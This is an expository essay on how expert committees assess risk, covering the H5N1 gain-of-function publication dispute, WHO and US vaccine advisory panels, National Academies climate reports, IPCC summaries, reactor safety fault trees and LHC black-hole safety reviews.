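In late 2011 and early 2012, two groups of experts with different memberships considered the same two scientific papers and gave opposite advice. The papers concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions of the virus that spread between ferrets. The NIH had funded both teams.

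The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its advisory panel on the misuse of biology, whether journals should publish the H5N1 experiments. The board unanimously advised journals to print the general conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation, signed by 22 members. Most of the signatories were microbiologists or public-health specialists, but they also included a retired judge and a scientist from a biodefence institute. They called the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and compared the moment to Asilomar.

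The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The list of participants, copied by the blog afludiary (2012), includes nine people who clearly worked on influenza: six directors of WHO influenza centres, a scientist from a WHO laboratory for H5 viruses, and Fouchier and Kawaoka. Three more headed virology departments, one of them Fouchier's own. The other ten were mainly health officials, along with editors from the two journals, the chair of the American board, the head of the NIH institute that had paid for the studies, and one ethicist. Commentators have described the group as mostly influenza researchers, which is a slight exaggeration.

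The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. It argued that health agencies could use the results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that no system existed for passing withheld details to the people who needed them. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) that only two participants opposed publishing in full: Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that funded the work.

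The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers.

| Meeting | Who took part | Advice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB, late 2011 | Mostly microbiologists and public-health specialists | Withhold key details of both papers | Unanimous |
| WHO, February 2012 | About half influenza researchers or virologists, including both study leaders | Publish both in full after a delay | All but two |
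| NSABB, March 2012 | The same board, with 18 members voting | Publish Kawaoka's paper in full | Unanimous |
| | | Publish Fouchier's after further revision | 12 to 6 |

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of the split vote. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, that the findings might improve surveillance, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's revised paper could still enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that countries with the virus could make much use of the findings soon.

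Membership may explain only part of the difference, because the WHO meeting also had a different task. Its participants were to find practical answers on access to the results and on storing the viruses, and to leave the wider social questions for later. WHO also had an interest of its own. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that it wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples. He added that society should decide how much safety is enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race".

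The board's reversal also has an innocent explanation, since the researchers had revised their papers and supplied unpublished data between its two meetings. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, did not accept this as the full explanation. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his complaint that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and would be affected by the board's advice. He also complained that nobody from front-line surveillance had spoken and that the classified security briefing was nearly useless. Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP, but Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*,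 reported the same charge for the journal *Nature*, which was about to publish one of the papers.

The NIH rejected the accusation, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). NIH official Amy Patterson wrote that the board's members were impartial experts, that two of the speakers worked on surveillance, and that many members had praised the briefing. She had sent the board the draft agenda a week beforehand and could find no comment from Osterholm.

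Neither letter is conclusive. Osterholm's best point is that the NIH had funded the research, provided the board's staff and picked its witnesses. An agency in that position can influence a committee without changing a single member, and even without meaning to. But Fauci had at least as much reason as anyone in Geneva to want the papers published, and he voted against his apparent interest. A stake in the outcome only somewhat predicted a person's view.

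Both journals published in 2012. No one is known to have misused the papers, though that alone doesn't vindicate the majority.

### The secret committee of 2009

WHO had already faced a dispute over its influenza advisers. In June 2009 it declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 strain, on the advice of an Emergency Committee whose membership it kept secret. The declaration activated contracts for governments to buy large amounts of vaccine. The pandemic was milder than planners had feared, and many governments had doses left over, as the United States had after its 1976 swine influenza programme.

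In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* article *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* that some of the experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs or vaccines. WHO had not disclosed these ties when it published the guidance. Politicians at the Council of Europe, a human-rights body, accused WHO of a lack of transparency. Other critics noted that in 2009 WHO had removed a phrase about enormous numbers of deaths from a description of pandemics on its website, and claimed that WHO had made it easier to declare a pandemic in order to benefit vaccine makers.

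WHO answered that secrecy protected the committee's members from outside pressure. It released their names in August 2010, when the pandemic was over.

In 2011, an international review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for lacking adequate procedures to disclose and manage conflicts of interest. It also concluded that WHO's website had caused confusion about the disputed definition, but that WHO had not changed its formal criteria to force a declaration.

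The finding deserves some weight, but less than one from a fully independent inquiry, because WHO's director-general had appointed the reviewers. The secrecy also weakened WHO's defence. Outsiders could not look for evidence of influence while the members' names were secret, so the lack of such evidence proved little. WHO's worry about lobbying was reasonable, but it could have published the names after the committee's first meeting.

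### Replacing the American vaccine committee

In the disputes over crops and influenza, critics feared that industry or fellow researchers would capture the committees, but a politician can do so more directly by appointing the members.

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director decides, but most private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements.

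Kennedy called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, 2026). His department gave a second reason for dismissing the members, which was that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority before 2028. Members serve staggered terms to prevent any single official from choosing the whole committee, so the second reason is closer to an objection to that safeguard than to a criticism of the members.

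The first reason is an empirical claim, which Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, tested with colleagues in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025). The share of the committee's members reporting a conflict of interest fell from about two in five in 2000 to about one in twenty in 2024. Such low rates are poor grounds for dismissing every member, though they do not rule out subtler loyalties.

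The new members soon weakened the committee's recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, without a committee vote. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued. The Academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) argues that the department bypassed its long-standing evidence-based procedures for making vaccine policy. The government told the court that the committee was purely advisory and that Kennedy could change the schedule without it.

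On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, sided largely with the medical groups in a preliminary ruling, finding that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement. He wrote that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines", even on a generous reading. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, the new schedule and votes from three meetings.

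The ruling has weak points. Since only two appointments survived, Murphy must have suspended at least four of the six members whose experience he accepted. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that David Barron, the chief judge of the appeals court, said at a hearing on 6 October that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, asked how a judge could assess a scientist's qualifications. He was speaking to The Defender, the news site of a campaign group that Kennedy once chaired, for *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Levi has a point, but the law's requirement for balance has little effect if no court can enforce it.

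Each side accuses the other's committee of capture, and either accusation could explain why the advice changed when the members did. Advice from other panels provides a partial check. WHO, on the advice of its own vaccine experts, recommends hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, as the old American committee did. Some rich countries where the infection is rare, such as Denmark, vaccinate only newborns at higher risk, so the new committee's vote was not absurd in itself. The way Kennedy formed the committee is stronger evidence of capture than the vote. He was a minister with well-known views, and he removed every member at once and picked successors who, in a judge's estimate, mostly lacked experience of the subject.

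The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members, leaving the rest of the ruling in place. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026. The CDC invited nominations for new members at the end of October, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Kennedy has seated no replacements. The committee last met in December 2025. Its next meeting is scheduled for late February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post sympathetic to Kennedy's programme.

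Meanwhile the old recommendations remain in effect, but there are none for new vaccines. When the FDA approved Moderna's new type of flu vaccine in August 2026, most private insurers did not have to cover it. Former members told The Guardian that a working committee could have considered earlier second doses for children in areas with measles outbreaks, according to UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US*. One former member, Noel Brewer, said a new recommendation usually takes 12 to 18 months from first consideration to adoption.

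## Writing a consensus report: the National Academies on climate change

The National Academies ask most of their committees for a consensus report, a single text that all the members agree to sign. Between 1979 and 1983, the Academies published two influential reports on carbon dioxide and the climate. Climate scientists still admire the first, but historians have accused the chairman of the second of playing down the danger.

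### How the Academies reach a single text

The sponsor and the Academies' staff first agree on the statement of task. A committee of the governing board must then approve it, along with the work plan and budget, according to an archived guide from the National Academies. The Academies can therefore reject a loaded question before anyone starts to answer it.

The Academies then appoint the members provisionally. For committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the public has 20 days to object that the panel lacks some expertise or leans one way, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*.

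The committee usually hears evidence in public but deliberates in private. The National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, says closed meetings keep findings free from outside influence. The public gets a short summary of these meetings that lists who attended. Privacy makes it easier for members to change their minds, but outsiders cannot tell who gave way to whom.

Outside reviewers next compare the draft with the statement of task. The National Academies want the report to answer every part of the task, stay within the task and the members' expertise, and make uncertainty clear. The final report carries the members' names, but a consensus report also represents the Academies' own position on the task, according to *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

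A member who cannot accept the text may write a dissent, but few do, because it is usually easier to negotiate the wording until everyone can accept it.

### Five days at Woods Hole

In 1979 President Carter proposed replacing imported oil with synthetic fuel made from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than oil does. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the predictions were that the gas would warm the planet. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a panel of nine that met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. Eight of the nine came from outside the Academies' Climate Research Board, which oversaw the study, according to the member lists in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979).

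In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and their fellow panel members asked how much the surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Climate scientists call this warming climate sensitivity. The panel did not try to forecast how much fuel people would burn, and said it was not competent to predict how society would develop.

They relied mainly on general circulation models, computer programs that divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Two groups had built such models independently, one under Syukuro Manabe at a government laboratory in Princeton and one under James Hansen at a NASA institute in New York. Only one of the groups' five results had been published.

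| Model run | How the panel learned of it | Seasons | Changing clouds | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Published paper | No | No | About 3°C (one hemisphere) |
| Manabe 2 | Unpublished manuscript | No | Yes | About 3°C (one hemisphere) |
| Manabe 3 | Personal communication | Yes | No | About 2°C |
| Hansen 1 | Research proposal | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
| Hansen 2 | Personal communication | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

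The panel did not average these figures. Hansen (2024) recalls that Charney was happy to have two models that disagreed, because he could trace the disagreement to their assumptions. In Hansen's model, rising air carried moisture too high because it did not mix with the drier air around it. Snow and ice also reached too far towards the equator, so there was more to melt and expose darker ground. Both faults exaggerate warming, while Manabe's runs tended to underestimate it.

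The panel took a lower bound of 2°C from Manabe's model runs and an upper bound of 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs. It then widened the range, lowering the bottom by only 0.5°C because it had found no sign of a strong cooling effect that the models had missed, and raising the top by 1°C because high clouds were harder to predict. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C in the middle. The panel called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

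It also had a check that required no large computer. Eventual warming equals the extra heat trapped, ΔQ, divided by λ, the additional heat that the Earth sheds for each degree it warms:

ΔT = ΔQ/λ

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. If only the temperature changes, λ is about 4 and the warming is 1°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which lowers λ to about 2 and raises the warming to 2°C. Allowing for melting snow and ice, and for uncertainty about clouds, the panel put λ at 1.7 ± 0.8, which gives a warming of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with a likely value of 2.4°C. The agreement between simple physics and two independently built models is a better reason to trust the range than any single computer run.

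### How the estimate has lasted

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range in 2013. Its latest assessment of climate sensitivity, from 2021, has a best estimate of 3°C, the same as the central figure from Woods Hole, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Research has ruled out much of the lower end of the earlier range.

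This comparison is weaker than a test against the outcome. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled from its preindustrial level, and the oceans will take much longer to warm in response, so nobody has observed the quantity that the panel estimated. The later assessors also knew the earlier figure. But the agreement is still impressive, because they drew on prehistoric climates, which the 1979 panel had barely used, and on four more decades of warming, which it could not have had. Hansen, however, now argues for a sensitivity above 4°C, which many of his colleagues think is too high.

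Nicholls (2019) calls the Charney report the first comprehensive assessment of global climate change due to carbon dioxide. "Comprehensive" seems the wrong word, since the report's foreword calls it preliminary and says it covers one aspect of the problem. Much of the report's success probably came from asking a question that nine physical scientists could answer in a week. The organisers of Asilomar had posed a similarly answerable question about bacteria.

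The panel's nine members did not say how sure they were of their range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The report's summary gives 3°C with a "probable error" of ±1.5°C, and statisticians traditionally use that term for a range with an even chance of containing the truth. If the errors followed a bell curve, the phrase would imply about a 9% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cool the planet, which the panel plainly did not believe. Elsewhere the report says that the warming "will be in the range", as if the limits were firm. A reader could therefore put the chance of warming above 4.5°C at one in four or close to zero.

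### Seven subjects and one synthesis

The Charney panel warned that deep ocean water might absorb heat and delay visible warming by decades, by which time substantial change would be inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Climate Research Board, concluded in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that his board, less happy with how the study had come about, complained in October 1979 of "hurried and irregular procedures". Congress then ordered a much broader study, including economic and social effects, in the Energy Security Act of 1980. The board chose William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to lead it. Money arrived late, and the report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983 at nearly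 500 pages.

No member could master every subject, so the committee divided the work among specialists.

| Subject | Main authors | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Future emissions | William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, economists | Carbon dioxide doubles around 2070 in the average case, later than many had thought |
| Carbon cycle | Four scientists, each writing a part | Dispute over how much carbon forests release |
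| Climate | Joseph Smagorinsky | Sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5°C, as in 1979 |
| Detection | A panel under Gunter Weller | Records do not yet confirm warming from carbon dioxide; sensitivity may be in the lower half of the range |
| Sea level | Roger Revelle | A rise of about 70 cm in a century, perhaps much faster afterwards |
| Farming | Paul Waggoner | Little harm to American crops soon, except possibly from scarcer irrigation water |
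| Welfare and policy | Thomas Schelling, economist | The world may have very different problems in 50 or 100 years |

The climate chapter in the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reuses excerpts from the Charney report, so the committee had not abandoned the earlier physics. Staff member Jesse Ausubel wrote a 90-page synthesis, edited by Nierenberg, of what all the members could endorse. It called for more research, including on alternative fuels, but no immediate change in energy policy. In his preface, Nierenberg summed up the mood as "concern, but not panic".

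### The dispute over Nierenberg's synthesis

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell published *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, an attack on how Nierenberg had run the committee. They argued that scientists were moving towards a consensus that carbon dioxide was a serious problem, and that he had used the synthesis to challenge that consensus. In their reading, the physical scientists had described a danger that people then alive might face, while Schelling wrote as if it lay beyond the lifetimes of current decision-makers. They said the synthesis reflected the economists' outlook and gave the most reassuring interpretation wherever the evidence was uncertain. They also cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a reviewer who had protested that the draft conveyed an impression of "let's cool it".

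Nierenberg and colleagues replied using the committee's minutes and letters. They argued that the chairman had brought in economists because Congress had asked for the economics, not to dilute the science. The first 13 of the executive summary's 21 paragraphs are purely scientific. The suggestion that climate sensitivity might be low came from Weller's panel, and the estimate of 70 cm of sea-level rise came from Revelle. Weinberg, a critical reviewer, wanted the report to promote nuclear power, and another critical reviewer complained that the draft did too little to calm extreme fears. John Perry, the committee's former executive secretary, wrote in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection.

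Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Nicolas Nierenberg, the reply's first author, is the chairman's son. Oreskes and Conway later made the chairman a central figure in *Merchants of Doubt*, their book about scientists who defended industries. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which went on to dispute much of climate science. But his later politics are not evidence of what he did to a report in 1983.

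The reply is more convincing on whether the members agreed than on how the report was edited. It names a source for each passage that the critics called distorted, and no member is known to have objected. But its authors could not find the draft that the reviewers saw or the committee's response to them. Silence is also weaker evidence of agreement when each member has written one chapter and knows little about the others.

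Physics alone could not establish that waiting was the right advice. In 1980 an earlier Academy group under Schelling had written, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." If so, waiting does little harm. But if the oceans hide the warming for decades, as the Charney panel feared, the evidence arrives after much of the damage has become unavoidable. Experience since then supports the Charney panel on this point. Scientists did not agree until the mid-1990s that they could detect a human influence on the climate, and the likely range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2013 as in 1979.

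It would still be unfair to single out the committee. Two days earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency had released a gloomier report, which forecast more than 5°C of warming by 2100 but also proposed no immediate cuts. The agency thought that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would be effective, and that such a ban was politically impossible. The JASON group had also stopped short of urging action. But although *Changing Climate* recommended research, the Reagan administration used it to dismiss the agency's warning and justify complacency.

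### Do consensus reports err towards reassurance?

Oreskes later helped turn the complaint about one report into a general claim. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", preferring the less alarming of the predictions that the evidence allows. They attribute this to professional norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist looks foolish for wrongly predicting a catastrophe but careful for predicting too little. This bias would not require money or political pressure, so declarations of interest would not reveal it.

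Their cases include Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The Quebec science site Pieuvre, citing Oreskes, reports two broader checks. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that sea level had risen faster than two of the three previous IPCC reports had predicted. A 2009 review of hundreds of studies listed several effects that scientists had underestimated and none that they had overestimated.

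Such lists suggest a bias but do not measure it, because a reviewer who looks for surprises may find mostly bad ones. Global temperature gives a more complete test. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the team allowed for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences. The projections that missed did not all underestimate the warming.

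Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists sometimes predict too much. In 1990 the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions grew unchecked. Warming over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because some gases increased less than the panel had assumed. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound source, and the panel withdrew it three years later.

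Assessments of global temperature, where scientists have long records and well-tested physics, show no clear tendency to understate warming. The better examples of underestimation involve ice sheets and ozone, where rare or poorly understood processes matter most. New technologies are more like ice sheets in this respect.

### Governments at the editing table

The Academies keep a sponsor away from the draft until review is over, while the IPCC does the reverse with its summaries for policymakers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends the IPCC as a model for a large AI conference and describes the first stages of the panel's process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, a bureau selects the authors for expertise and balance, and the authors settle disagreements by discussion without voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard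 terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%.

Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line. They do not vote either, so one determined country can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting.

In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. After a long argument, the meeting changed "appreciable" human influence to "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by income from the summary, because delegates feared the charts would be used in treaty negotiations. The charts stayed in the longer report, where far fewer people would see them.

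These changes made the summaries less informative but did not reverse the findings. In return, governments found it hard to disown a text that their own delegates had approved line by line. This arrangement protects strong conclusions better than tentative warnings, because delegates can dispute the wording of a strong finding but cannot remove it.

### What readers cannot see in an agreed text

A consensus report is good at conveying what specialists no longer dispute. The Charney panel reported that none of the model calculations predicted negligible warming, and a president's adviser could use that finding without having to work out which laboratory to believe. The 27 entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar meeting contain no comparable finding.

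The spread of opinion is much harder to recover. In 1982 George Woodwell, an ecologist on Nierenberg's committee, thought that clearing forests and other changes on land released 1.8 to 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year. Colleagues thought land might be absorbing carbon overall. The committee settled on a release of about 2 billion tons, which it described as the most that models of the air and ocean could accommodate. Later research supported Woodwell's opponents. The preface did mention a continuing controversy over the carbon cycle, but someone who read only the compromise figure would not have known that members disagreed about whether land was a source of carbon at all. Separate estimates from each member would have shown this disagreement, and researchers can combine such estimates numerically.

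Committees leave out unlikely extremes for a similar reason, since members can agree on the middle of a range more easily than on its edges. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. It left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because it did not think the published research could support a number. The report stated the omission, but many readers took 59 cm for the worst case.

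Under the cost-loss rule, if a flood would cost a city a hundred times as much as a higher sea wall, the city should build the wall when the chance of such a flood is above 1%. The best estimate doesn't give that chance. In 2021 the IPCC kept its likely range for sea level but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It attached no probability to that figure, so a city engineer would still have to estimate one.

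## Estimating accidents that have never happened: reactors and particle colliders

The designers of the first large nuclear power stations had no past meltdowns from which to estimate the risk. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a sufficiently bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, relied on a poll of experts to put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

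Later committees tried to calculate the probability of accidents that had never happened. Reactor engineers broke an accident down into smaller failures that had happened before, and physicists looked for places where collisions like those in their experiments had already occurred naturally.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts from one fault, such as a leaking pipe, and traces forward everything that could follow. A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, such as a loss of cooling, and traces backward to the failures that could cause it. Gates in the fault tree show how these failures combine. At an AND gate, all of them must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. At an OR gate, any one is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

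Suppose a reactor leaks once every 100 years on average. It has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. The fault tree joins the pumps at an AND gate, so both fail one time in 10,000. The event tree combines this with the leak rate, giving a yearly probability of a melted core of 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops every pump, such as a flooded basement. The tree then needs an OR gate, because cooling fails if the basement floods or if the pumps fail separately. The flood has a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times the probability of two separate failures.

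| Chance of a melted core per year | Failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 93,000 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If failures are independent, a third pump makes the reactor a hundred times safer. With the shared cause, it makes almost no difference.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a three-year, $3 million study of reactor accidents under MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, says that some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

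The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the results in October 1975. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one melt every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. According to the press release, someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The team had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred.

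After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the dispute. In their September report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers said they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had claimed its figure was accurate to within a factor of five, which implies a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The reviewers thought five was too small but did not offer another number.

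The reviewers' worst example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when each failed one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the probability was one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three rods, it was one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher.

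The team had also analysed a fire in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The team instead assumed that they could have failed at any moment, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

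Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team gave operators little credit for improvising, as operators did at Browns Ferry when they used a pump meant for another purpose to keep water in the reactor. Lewis and his colleagues called the general method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show that the risk was far below the upper limit set by experience so far.

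The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, the part most people read. They said it described the report poorly and understated the uncertainty. On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The Commission still supported wider use of the method, but with more caution.

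### Three Mile Island and the later record

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, while regulators worried more about large pipes breaking. This finding was the study's best result and did not depend on the disputed total. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The agency had publicized the reassuring total and neglected the more useful ranking of dangers. After the accident, official inquiries called for more use of fault trees, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered them important for licensing and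 inspections.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate would predict about one core melt. There have been five, not counting smaller fuel melts in early and experimental reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is a rate of 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, at the edge of the range that Lewis's group considered too narrow.

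This comparison is rough. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. A single tsunami caused all three core melts at Fukushima, so they count as closer to one piece of evidence than three. The United States has had one large core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and even if the estimate were exactly right, the chance of at least one would have been about one in five. Engineers have also modified many plants since 1979, so the later record partly reflects safer reactors than those Rasmussen's team studied.

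The figure was probably too low by a factor of a few rather than a hundred. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply that drew on studies by the power industry's research institute, argued that the study had more likely overstated the risk than understated it, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four. The limit of four has held up fairly well, but the claim that the study probably overstated the risk has not. Lewis's group was also right to doubt that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, as an earthquake caused the Fukushima tsunami.

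Researchers can test reactor risk estimates sooner by studying near misses than by waiting for meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC review of 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. The reviewers found 169 events that could have led towards severe core damage and judged 52 of them significant, ranking Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

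### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before new colliders started up, some people feared that the machines might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could draw a useful fault tree for these accidents, because there were no records of the steps that would lead to them.

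Reviewers of collider safety relied on evidence from cosmic rays. These particles from space have been striking the Earth, Moon and stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. The reviewers argued that if such collisions were dangerous, they would already have destroyed these bodies.

In 2008 CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, asked five physicists, four of them its own, to update the safety report it had commissioned in 2003 on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions had hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth had therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the larger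 Sun about a billion.

The comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle almost at rest, so whatever it makes flies onward and may pass straight through the Earth. Two LHC beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to stay. For black holes, the group closed the gap with three arguments:

- Tiny black holes should evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Most physicists expect this, but nobody has observed it.
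- If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made. The process that could remove the charge relies on principles close to those behind Hawking radiation, so it would probably fail too.
- If black holes were nevertheless both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop them. Any that could eat the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers still see them.

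The last argument came from a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, accuses the group of stating the cosmic-ray argument more strongly than Giddings and Mangano had. They conceded that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap such black holes in every scenario, and their case rested on eight white dwarfs. The criticism of the group's confident tone is fair, although the group did explain the gap and why the argument needed dense stars. Mangano also belonged to the group, so it was partly reviewing a member's work, and it did so for his employer.

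### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

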